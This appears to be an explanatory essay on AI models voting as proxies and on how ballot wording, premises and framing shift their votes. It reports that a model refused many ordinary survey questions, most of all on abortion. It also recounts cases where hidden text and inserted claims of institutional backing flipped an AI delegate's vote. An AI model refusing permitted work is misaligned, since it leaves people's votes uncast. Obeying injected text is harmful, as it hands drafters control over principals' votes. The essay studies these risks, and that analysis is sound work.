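# Ballot wording and mass vote shifts when many voters share one AI proxy model

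## How an AI proxy votes on a question its principal never discussed

An AI proxy is an AI system that votes on behalf of a person, its principal. As with a proxy at a shareholders' meeting, the principal provides instructions and some information about their views, and the proxy votes on each item as it comes up. Most designs use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A long ballot will usually contain questions the principal never considered. The proxy has to infer a vote on those from this information and the ballot's wording, so whoever chooses the wording has some influence over the vote. If many voters' proxies run on the same model, the same wording may push many votes in the same direction.

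Long ballots are one reason a voter might want an AI proxy. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, and the official guide ran to 128 pages. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andy Hall observes that most voters he knows study the top of the ticket, skim a few propositions and then guess or leave blanks. Suppose a Californian hands a similar ballot to a proxy with a record showing that she rents, dislikes new taxes and has backed every clean-energy measure of the past decade. The ninth proposition would make farms meter their wells and pay a fee on the groundwater they pump, and she has never mentioned groundwater to anyone.

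### From the profile to the vote

The profile contains all the information the proxy has about its principal: stated views, past votes, biography, and instructions. The software around the model combines the profile and the ballot text into one long input, with an instruction to vote as this person would. In the groundwater case, the principal's support for clean energy suggests a yes vote, since people who back clean energy often back conservation, but her dislike of new taxes suggests a no vote, since people who dislike new taxes often dislike new fees. Her record doesn't show which of these views matters more to her.

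The model produces an answer anyway, using what its training suggests about how people with records like hers tend to think and which views of groundwater rules were common in its training text. This answer is an inferred vote, and the regular way in which a model turns a profile and a ballot text into a vote is its inference rule. Even without a profile, a model will lean one way on the well fee, and that lean is the model default. The default hardly matters on taxes, where her record is extensive, but it may decide her vote on groundwater.

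Now put two titles on the measure. One is "Protects drinking water by measuring farm pumping", the other "Imposes a new fee on farm wells", and both are accurate. The first makes the conservation half of her profile look relevant, the second the tax half. This is ballot framing: the choice of terms, premises, order and supporting text with which someone puts a question whose substance stays the same. The drafter is whoever writes or shapes that text and may want a particular result. If 58 percent of a model's inferred votes come out yes under the first title and 49 percent under the second, the wording effect is nine percentage points. (The figures are only an illustration; experiments on wording supply real ones.)

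Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, write the same procedure down as a formula. Their setting is a mutual fund, whose many small investors mostly leave the voting of shares to the fund's manager. For investor $i$ with preferences $x_i$ and a proposal $p_k$, a policy function gives the probability that the investor would approve:

$$\pi(x_i, p_k) = P(y_{ik} = 1 \mid x_i, p_k)$$

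The fund then adds up $\sum_i v_i\,\pi(x_i, p_k)$, where $v_i$ is the investor's share of the money in the fund. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, which prompts an existing model instead of training it further on people's choices, all investors share one function $\pi$, and their votes differ only because their $x_i$ differ. The paper assumes this, but it is also a fair description of running everyone's proxy on one model.

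The model receives $p_k$ as text, so two wordings of one proposal are different inputs, and nothing in the formula guarantees the same output. The effect of a different output on the vote depends on how the fund counts. Fulay and colleagues allow it either to add the probabilities or to round each one to a yes or a no. If a new wording lowers an investor's probability of a yes from 0.52 to 0.48, the proposal loses 4 percent of her weight when the fund adds probabilities and all of it when the fund rounds.

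*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that need not consult its principal when her past behaviour clearly indicates a position, but asks clarifying questions when it cannot determine one confidently. Such a proxy would ask about the groundwater measure if its confidence reliably reflected how well it knew her position. However, a well-chosen ballot title might make it both more likely to vote yes and more confident in that vote. The excerpt also describes possible future ballots with hundreds of items, and a proxy that kept asking questions about them would save voters little time.

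A deeper difficulty, which AI Frontiers also raises, is that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate rather than holding them ready-made. Our Californian may have no view on groundwater for a proxy to represent. She might come to any of several views, depending partly on how someone first put the matter to her. Fulay and colleagues hope that better models will predict how an investor would vote with more time and knowledge. That is a reasonable goal, but it leaves the principal with little to check the vote against, because she never had an opinion on the question.

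Hall tried the procedure on himself. He and Claude summarised his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of proposals based on ideology rather than evidence. He then gave his delegate a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human-rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own. When he added text to the proposal that human readers could not see, it recommended voting yes. His profile had worked well on the original proposal but did not stop the hidden text from reversing the recommendation. This is anecdotal evidence from one person and one proposal, and hidden instructions are more like a security attack than a change in framing.

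### Advice and delegation

Hall's delegate only recommended how to vote, so he could overrule it. When a principal delegates the vote itself, the proxy casts it without anyone reviewing it first.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He said he usually votes for Republicans, except those in the Make America Great Again movement. Later he brought up immigrants and refugees, an issue where he places himself on the left. A proxy that looked only at his usual party would probably have guessed wrong on that issue, and he would not have been there to correct it. He also discounted what ChatGPT told him because he considers it "kind of a people pleaser".

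Other voters have asked an AI whom to vote for and been given a name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in the open primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election. The voter knew the race and could reject the advice.

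The difference between asking an AI for voting advice and delegating a vote to it can be small in practice. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), journalists posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the supposed voters said they had no time to read about the candidates, every chatbot except Google's Gemini produced a list of candidates to match their stated preferences. A voter who copies such a list onto the ballot has effectively delegated the vote.

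Researchers at Princeton got far fewer recommendations, probably because they did not press ChatGPT for one. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that participants in five states with close Senate races put set questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 voting-advice answers before the midterms and in 34 of 616 the week after. ChatGPT can also draw on a memory of past conversations, which works as a sort of accidental profile. Of the 34 recommendations, 17 came with memory on and 17 with it off. Across all questions, memory moved the slant of answers towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it (p = .07 for the latter). These results give little support to the idea that a profile would override the model's default, although a profile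 made for voting could well have more effect than a memory of ordinary chats.

### What people use now

Most voters do not even ask chatbots for advice on how to vote. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026 and found that 8 percent were using chatbots for information about the elections (Fingerlakes1.com, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Forty percent of those users, or about 3 percent of adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Hall and two colleagues estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice, but that is a much wider category. In an April poll, 63 percent of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate (Verasight, *Views on AI in elections*, 2026).

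Figures from elsewhere are similar in size. Nearly 5 percent of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May, and one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so in October 2025, according to figures cited in Erikson (2026), *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice outright in March 2026.

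Delegation is further along in shareholder voting. Large investors have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at thousands of annual meetings. Two of them, ISS and Glass Lewis, hold over 90 percent of that market, and Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing a vote by 20 percentage points, so the power of a single shared adviser predates AI. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm replaced the advisers with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reports that the platform manages votes and analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings, and describes its role as to "assist with voting". Proxy IQ therefore advises the fund manager, to which clients had mostly delegated their votes already. Wells Fargo has also adopted an AI-enabled tool, according to the Harvard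 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive*, though ISS kept its influence through the 2026 season.

The representatives that Fulay and colleagues propose would go beyond advice and vote for each small investor separately. Nobody has deployed them. Under the proposal, investors would receive a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, so that they could correct their representative over time. This would restore some of the safety of advice, but it is doubtful that many would read the notices. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, 2 percent of those eligible took part.

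Full delegation is closest to happening in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is an online organisation that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold, and programs on the blockchain can carry out the result automatically. Turnout is often well below 10 percent, which makes automatic voters appealing. Hall reports that the blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for DAOs, and that the Arbitrum DAO has seen proposals for personalised voting agents.

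*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested such a voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. It received the proposal, the forum discussion, the running tally and the record of similar proposals, and had to choose the option that would best serve the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final outcome in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human who had voted at least five times.

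That number is limited evidence of the agent's judgment. In the median proposal the winning option had 99 percent of the voting power, and an agent that goes along with the obvious choice will do well on such a record. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60 percent or less, agreement fell to 54.2 percent, and close votes are the ones a drafter would try to influence. The agent also had no individual principal, so the result doesn't show whether it could represent one.

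Even perfect agreement between an agent's votes and past human votes would not show that the agent resists manipulation. Capponi and colleagues gave the agent each proposal only in the wording the human voters had seen, so a framing that swayed both in the same direction counts as a success. Measuring resistance requires putting the same proposal in two wordings and comparing the votes. An agent could match 93 percent of past outcomes and still change its vote on a third of reworded proposals. The people who wrote the proposals also had no reason to tailor them to an AI reader. One side result suggests that the text strongly influences the agent's vote. Without the forum discussion and the tallies, the agent chose differently on only 4 percent of proposals, so the proposal's content, the proposer's reputation and past cases were enough to determine nearly all of its choices. Capponi and colleagues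 leave adversarial tests to future work.

No known public election counts votes cast by AI proxies. Reporting on the 2026 midterms describes chatbots giving advice, and AI Frontiers, which is sympathetic to the idea of proxy voting, calls it far more speculative than helping people decide how to vote.

### A million proxies on one model

If people do start using AI proxies, many voters may well share the same model. Pew found in 2026 that 49 percent of US adults use chatbots and 44 percent use ChatGPT (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Roughly nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT, though many also use other chatbots and ChatGPT offers more than one model. The important measure is model share, the fraction of all proxy votes that one model casts.

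Voters react differently to a slanted ballot title. Some don't notice the slant, some resent it, and many decided weeks earlier because of what a neighbour told them. When a million voters use proxies that run on the same model, every proxy applies the same inference rule to the same text. The proxies differ only in their voter profiles, and most profiles contain almost nothing about a subject like groundwater, so there is little to make the proxies vote differently.

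Some of a proxy's errors on such questions will be unintended. A reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot, and Claude summarized it as being all about giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about big money in politics. If Claude had been voting for a hundred thousand Californians, its reading could have changed many votes at once. But nobody chose which side that reading would help, and a misreading of the next measure might help the other side.

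Deliberate framing exploits the same regularity in the model, but somebody chooses the direction. Hall imagines a California housing measure in 2028 whose sponsors test its language against the major models before they file it. Suppose they try four honest wordings, which move the yes share by +6, +2, −3 and −5 points. The model has no bias on average across these wordings, but the sponsors file the first one. A company that tampers with its own model is a separate problem, because it doesn't need to change the ballot text. With a single proxy, the choice of wording might change one vote or none. For a whole electorate, the question is how much of the six-point shift remains in the total when a million proxies, each with its own profile, receive the same sentence.

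## How the wording of a question changes one proxy's vote

A new wording changes a proxy's vote only when it shifts the proxy's inference enough to turn a yes into a no, or a no into a yes. For the Californian's proxy, that is much more likely on groundwater than on taxes. Most experiments so far have varied the wording without giving the model a profile, so their results apply mainly to cases like groundwater. A drafter can choose loaded terms, build a claim into the question, describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss, or mention who supports the measure. The evidence on these techniques varies a lot in quality.

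### Contested terms

Opponents in a political dispute often use different names for the same thing, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested how much such terms change a model's answers. Their test set, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics across the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with matched pairs of questions for each topic and country. In one British pair, the first version refers to military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second to assistance to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". Ten models answered every version five times on a five-point scale of agreement and five times in free text of up to 50 words. A panel of three models scored the free-text answers on the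 same scale.

The shift for each model is a difference between two averages:

$$F = \bar{Y}_{\text{pro}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{anti}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{pro}}$ is the model's average stance when the question uses one side's terms, and $\bar{Y}_{\text{anti}}$ is its average when the question uses the other side's. Higher scores mean more support for the side labelled "pro". If the choice of terms had no effect on a model's average stance, $F$ would be zero. $F$ averaged 0.74 points and was positive for all ten models in both formats.

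A shift of that size usually weakens an answer without reversing it, because a model that answers "agree" (4 on the scale) has to drop by more than a point to cross the midpoint. Averaged across the multiple-choice and free-text formats, answers reversed in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. Voting is more like multiple choice, where the rates were higher, at 24.0 and 7.3 percent. In free text they were 9.8 and 1.2 percent, though the open-weight figure ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on the scoring model.

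The difference between open and closed models in these averages does not hold for every model. GPT-6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, reversed on 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed on at most 0.9 percent. A model's own score is therefore a better guide to choosing a proxy than whether the model is open.

These percentages count pairs of questions on which the models gave their own stances with no profile to go by, so they do not mean that one voter in six would get a different vote. On a question where the model's answer reversed, a proxy whose profile contains little information might well reverse too, while a proxy whose principal had written at length about Ukraine probably would not. The measure also misses some changes that would matter on a ballot, such as a move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". That move is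 not a reversal, but it could decide the vote of a proxy that must vote yes or no.

Chance explains some of the reversals. When asked the same multiple-choice question five times, Qwen 3.6 27B crossed the midpoint between runs on 10.9 percent of the terminology items, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 8.7 percent. But random reversals should go both ways about equally often, and in free text, 7.2 percent of all pairs reversed towards the side whose terms the question used, while only 0.3 percent reversed away from it.

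The choice of terms mattered most on Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and least on immigration (0.28). The immigration result is surprising because the usual example of loaded language comes from that topic. Results barely differed among the three countries.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions do not mean quite the same thing, since "unprovoked" is a claim about who is to blame for the war. This is not much of an objection for ballot framing, because the military aid would be the same under either version and a drafter who wanted a particular result could choose between them.

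### Built-in premises

Ballot text can also contain a premise, as in "To relieve overcrowded emergency rooms, shall the state...?" Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report an average shift of 1.14 points for premises, which is larger than the shift for terms. This number is weaker evidence about votes, though, because the premise test compared two different statements rather than two versions of one question. For example, one American item was the statement that immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, and its counterpart was the statement that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs.

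A model could firmly accept the tax claim and mildly reject the wage claim without changing its view of immigration, and this would still count as a shift. The open-weight models' multiple-choice answers closely resemble this case. They averaged 4.29 on the pro-side statements and 2.47 on the anti-side ones. Reversing the scale for the anti-side statements turns 2.47 into 3.53, which leaves a gap of 0.76. In 70.8 percent of the combinations of model, topic and country, the model agreed with the pro-side statements and disagreed with the anti-side ones, which is a consistent position. In 19.9 percent it agreed with both sets, which is the result a drafter would hope for, and those cases account for 38 percent of the gap.

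The free-text premise questions took the form "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?", which naturally invites an explanation. Shifts in this format ranged from 0.70 points for GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 for Mistral Large. Ballots do not ask voters "how" questions, so the largest shifts in the study are probably the least relevant to voting.

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) separated the premise from the question. Experts set the right answers for 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics, and nine open models answered many variants of the written cases. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the right category is "courts". One variant might ask whether this is a courts question, and another whether it is a consumer question. Either could also add a selective premise, such as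 the customer's dissatisfaction with the closed shop.

On multiple-choice versions, the models were right 55 to 62 percent of the time when the question was neutral, 70 to 90 percent when it named the right option, and 48 to 62 percent when it named a wrong one. Naming a wrong option lowered accuracy more than adding a misleading premise to a neutral question. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 27.5 percent with a wrong option named and 85.2 percent with a misleading premise. The gap was smaller for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 61.0 and 67.4 percent.

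This matters for ballots because a yes/no question has to name one side, so somebody must choose between "Shall the county keep the fee?" and "Shall the county repeal the fee?" Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested also did better when the right answer was yes than when it was no, which suggests a general bias towards yes. No model got every yes/no variant of any case right, but each case had more than fifty variants, and a single wrong answer meant failing the case. The models were also fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first.

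The same pull appears in votes inferred from profiles. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and asked four models to predict their votes on pairs of opposing statements. GPT-4o-mini, the small model behind the DAO voting agent described earlier, predicted 65 percent support for a government pension for everyone over 65. Its agreement rates imply 97 percent support for the opposing statement, that people should earn pensions individually and the government should not provide them universally. It therefore predicted support for both statements in at least 62 percent of cases. For the larger GPT-4o, the figures were 67 and 43 percent, so the overlap could be as small as 10 percent.

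Some of the other pairs are not real opposites. A person can think that people should eat less meat and also that they should be free to eat as much as they like. But the pension pair is close to a direct contradiction. Here GPT-4o-mini did have a biography of every voter, including party, income, religion and occupation, and it still answered yes to almost everything about pensions.

### Gains and losses

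A ballot can describe the same budget measure as keeping 200 of 600 teaching posts or as cutting 400. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people tend to prefer a certain outcome when they read what each option would save, and a gamble when they read what each would lose.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models the same kind of choice. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. A safe programme saves 200 for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. The loss version instead says that 400 people will die for certain under the safe programme. With nothing else to read, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option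 84 percent of the time under gain wording and 5 percent under loss wording.

The models could then read up to two, three or four short information cards of their choice, on matters such as cost, timing and reliability. The gap was smaller than without cards in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points without cards to 11 with a limit of two and 4 with a limit of four. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with a limit of four, where the gap was 66 points, compared with 60 without cards and 36 with a limit of two.

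A proxy may be safer if it reads the whole measure and not just the title, but the results with cards don't establish this. Most of the cards contained reasons to avoid the gamble, so the models may have moved towards the safe option without becoming any less sensitive to the wording. With no cards, paraphrases that kept the same numbers and the same gain or loss frame still changed the gap by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model.

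None of these six models reasoned before answering. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps, seem much more stable on such problems. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave similar choices between gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were largely insensitive to the order of the options and to whether they were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to both, and more sensitive to gain or loss wording than the people were. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

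This is encouraging because a new proxy could easily run on a reasoning model, though the benefit may not carry over to politics. A model can calculate that two descriptions of a gamble have the same expected payoff, but it cannot calculate whether "government" or "regime" is the fair word. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues switched reasoning off for Qwen and all three closed models, so POLI-SHIFT does not show whether reasoning would help with contested terms.

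Advice is a little closer to voting than gambling is. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss in high-stakes requests for advice. Across seven models, this changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most of the changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common. If a proxy abstains when uncertain, a change to or from uncertainty could still add or remove a vote.

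### Claims about who supports a measure

The main evidence is Hall's account in Free Systems, and it is thin. After testing his personal delegate, Hall built a second agent and gave it a detailed voting policy modelled on that of ISS, the proxy adviser, covering board accountability, shareholder rights, executive pay and transparency. He got this agent to agree with ISS more than 90 percent of the time on 35 real shareholder proposals. He then reworded proposals and found that a baseline agent without the policy was easy to persuade, while the agent with the policy resisted most of the rewordings. He does not give counts for either agent.

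The agent's vote flipped on one proposal, which asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity, equity and inclusion efforts. ISS had opposed the proposal, and at first so did the agent, on the ground that it strayed from governance into running the company. Hall then added an "evaluation framework" that described the subject as a priority for institutional investors and claimed that major asset managers had publicly supported such ideas. The agent switched to yes, although the requested report was unchanged. The hidden text that reversed his personal delegate's vote also relied on claims of institutional backing.

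Considering endorsements is sensible, since a voter who trusts the teachers' union learns something useful from its support for a school bond. Hall's agent went wrong by accepting a claim of support from the text it was judging without checking whether the claim was true. Hall concedes that an "evaluation framework" would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. The detailed policy isn't a complete defence either, since small changes in its wording noticeably changed how often the agent agreed with ISS.

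### How much a profile helps

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested how information about the user affects a model's answers. They put short biographies before neutrally worded survey questions, using 2,700 combinations of political ideology, race, gender, age and education. The word "liberal" or "conservative" moved the answers of every model they could analyse in the expected direction. The other characteristics had small and uneven effects. This analysis leaves out Falcon 3 and Gemini because too few of their answers were usable.

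The table compares these results with the effect of contested terms, using multiple-choice answers for both.

| Model | Shift from changing the terms (points) | Shift from changing the user from conservative to liberal (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.97 |
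| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

For five of the eight models, changing a question's terms shifted the answer at least as much as changing the user's politics. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. The study never combined a biography with loaded terms, so it cannot show whether a stated ideology would cancel the effect of slanted wording, add to it or leave it unchanged.

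A more basic reason not to treat these biographies as proxy profiles is that the models were told who was asking, but not to vote as that person would. A profile has much more effect when the model is given that instruction. When Fulay and colleagues asked for predicted votes on contested policies, the predictions matched the model's default 92 percent of the time for Democrats but only 19 percent for Republicans. So a profile can largely override the default on familiar partisan questions.

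A user's biography can also affect whether the model answers. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 percent of questions from conservative users and 16.2 percent from liberal ones. It refused 72 percent of abortion questions overall. A proxy that refused a ballot question would leave its principal's vote uncast, even if the question was worded fairly.

### The pull of the model default

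On a question like the groundwater fee, a proxy can easily fall back on the model default. Fulay and colleagues show how strong this tendency can be. Besides predicting votes, which they call acting as a delegate, their models acted as trustees, a term from political theory for representatives who use their own judgment about what is best. In the simpler version, the model scored how good a yes and a no would be for the voter in the short and the long term, each out of 100. The program then combined the scores. For a yes vote the total was

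$$U_{\text{yes}} = \alpha\,u_{\text{short,yes}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long,yes}}$$

and likewise for a no vote, with the higher total deciding. A small $\alpha$ gives most of the weight to the long term.

The models' votes moved towards their own defaults when the instruction changed from predicting a person's vote, as a delegate, to judging the person's interests, as a trustee, with the long term counting most. The biographies were the same in both conditions. On contested policies, GPT-4o's agreement with its own default rose from 63 percent as a delegate to 83 percent as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 57 to 72 percent. Republican profiles accounted for much of the change. Across the models, their agreement with the default rose from 19 to 62 percent, while that of Democratic profiles fell from 92 to 86 percent.

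This can be desirable. On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation, Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent when the model judged long-term interests. A voter who wants a proxy to know more than they do might welcome that. But on an unfamiliar ballot question, a proxy has no expressed preference to copy, so it may act partly as a trustee even though nobody asked it to.

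The default that a proxy relies on in such cases also varies with the wording. If it were stable, the proxy might still misrepresent its principal, but it would do so in the same way under every title, and wording would matter less. With no profile, for example, GPT-4o-mini supported letting race and gender count in hiring and admissions, and it also supported judging applicants on merit alone without regard to either. Claude Sonnet opposed a ban on genetically modified food, then opposed allowing such food "because they are safe to consume". The second answer may have been an objection to the stated reason and not to the food, but a ballot would not record that distinction. The POLI-SHIFT results on contested terms measure the same instability, and they probably apply best to proxies that have to rely on the default.

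### How people respond to ballot wording

Wording can also sway human voters. Hastings and Cann (2014), in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, noted that ballot text was widely believed to be influential, though there was little evidence for this, and ran an experiment on titles. Research from Utah State University that year showed that a title's wording can influence voters' choices, according to The Journalist's Resource. Another survey experiment found that ballot language could change votes even on contentious measures about individual rights, but the effect was much smaller when respondents also learned which prominent interest groups had endorsed a position. Basic campaign information therefore greatly reduces the effect of slanted text, without necessarily removing it.

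Politicians behave as though wording matters. Yost recounts in *Ballot Initiative Experiment* that when Pennsylvania's Department of State wrote two ballot questions about ending disaster emergencies, Republican officials objected that the text was unfairly biased. In California in 2010, a court ordered changes to the ballot language of Propositions 22 and 23. According to *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, Fresno County failed to make the changes, so Californians voted on the same measures with two different wordings. This is a useful natural experiment, although Fresno's voters may differ from other Californians for reasons unrelated to the ballot.

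Pollsters can avoid that difficulty by assigning wordings at random. Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot Initiatives How Wording Matters* describes such a test on a real Pennsylvania measure in 2016. One group read the November ballot text, another read the text planned for the May primary, and a third read a version in common language. Random assignment is necessary because a person who has answered one version will remember it when answering the next. A model can answer every version in a fresh session with the same profile, so the effect of wording is much easier to measure on a single proxy than on a single human.

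Fewer studies directly compare the size of wording effects in people and models. Ge and colleagues gave both the same gambles and found conversational models more sensitive to wording than people. Chandramouli and Gernand found a 19-point gap between gain and loss questions among students who had opened at most one information card, and no clear gap among those who had read more. However, the students always saw the gain questions first, and the two sets of questions covered different topics, so wording may not explain the difference.

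Even if people and models responded identically in the laboratory, those results would not account for the campaign. Voters in a real election can hardly avoid hearing who supports a measure and who opposes it, and the human experiments suggest that this information weakens the effect of a slanted title. A proxy has only the information its software supplies. If that is little more than the ballot text, any endorsements it reads about will be the ones the drafter chose to mention.

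## How one wording effect becomes a large shift in votes

The same slanted title can change the votes of a few proxies or nearly half of them, depending on how many were already close to switching. A toy model can show why, but its numbers are made up rather than fitted to real proxies, so it only illustrates how the quantities relate.

### A push and a threshold

Suppose a proxy reads its principal's profile and arrives at a lean $x$ on the ballot question, positive for yes and negative for no. The wording adds a push $b$. The proxy votes yes if

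$$x + b > 0$$

Leans differ from proxy to proxy because profiles do. If they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, which measures their spread, the share of proxies voting yes is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\bar{x}+b}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

With a neutral title, 42 percent of the proxies vote yes if their leanings have a mean of −0.2, slightly towards no, and a spread of 1. A title that adds a push of 0.3 raises this to 54 percent. With the same mean and push but a spread of 0.25, the yes share rises from 21 to 66 percent, a shift almost four times as large.

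The push changes only the votes of proxies whose leans lie between −0.3 and 0. Many more proxies fall in that band when leans are bunched near zero than when they are widely spread. On a question like groundwater, which most profiles don't mention, the leans bunch around the model default, so a small push can move a large part of the group across the threshold at once.

### How tightly proxies might bunch

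Studies of synthetic survey respondents, which are models answering questions as a described person would, give some idea of the real spread. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 such respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one European Social Survey participant. They compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with each participant's own answers.

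People with the same profile gave varied answers. The profile explained only 19 percent of the variance in human answers, but 70 percent of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Repeating the question added little variety, since the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the human variation that the profile left unexplained. Two principals with similar profiles will therefore tend to get the same vote from their proxies, even if they would have voted differently themselves.

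When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes, the variation explained by the profile fell by about half and the answers moved closer together. In the toy model, halving the variance reduces a spread of 1 to about 0.71, and the push of 0.3 then raises the yes share from 39 to 56 percent. That shift is larger than with a spread of 1 but much smaller than with 0.25. A spread of 0.25 would require losing fifteen-sixteenths of the variance, so it is better to treat that case as an extreme. It might be less extreme for an obscure ballot measure than for the survey's questions, which covered familiar subjects such as trust and immigration.

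The study also suggests how a title might produce the push. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most, and when the researchers withheld that attribute, the second-ranked one became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. In the same way, the two groundwater titles could make different halves of the same profile look relevant. Suchecki and Florès did not vary the wording, so this is still a guess, but it would be easy to test.

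Profiles do not always influence a model's answers this much. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open-weight models on American survey data and found that adding a persona made minimal difference on most questions. They mainly examined how well the answers matched those of real respondents, so this is indirect evidence about spread.

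Bunching also depends on the instructions. When Fulay and colleagues asked models to judge voters' long-term interests instead of predicting their votes, average support for more immigration among the same 100 biographies rose from 59 to 92 percent. A majority that large can still be easy to shift if the spread is small, and the spread cannot be worked out from the yes share alone. In the toy model, a push of 0.3 towards no lowers a 92 percent yes share to 87 percent if the spread is 1, and to 58 percent if it is 0.25.

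Profiles may also become less informative with use. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns of "political deskilling", in which citizens who trust their digital representatives stop trying to understand what they are voting on. People who stop thinking about ballot questions will also stop expressing views on them, so their proxies would have to infer more of their votes.

### From one model's votes to the result

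Suppose 1,000,000 people vote on the groundwater measure, 40 percent of them by proxy, and one model casts 60 percent of the proxy votes, or 240,000. A new title changes 8 percent of the model's votes from no to yes and 3 percent from yes to no. Yes gains a net 5 percent of the model's votes, or 12,000, which raises its share of all votes by 1.2 percentage points. No loses the same number, so the margin moves by 2.4 points.

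Whether this shift changes the outcome depends on how close the vote is. If forecasters expect 49 percent yes under the old title, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the measure has a 31 percent chance of passing. The new title raises the expected share to 50.2 percent and the chance of passing to 54 percent, even though about 97 percent of all votes stay the same.

### Would independent voters move just as far?

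This arithmetic holds whether or not the proxies share a model. If a ballot title raises every voter's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points, it raises the expected yes share by 5 points, whether the voters decide independently or all copy one another. Politicians argued over slanted ballot titles long before AI, and a critic could reasonably say that proxies only change who reads the title.

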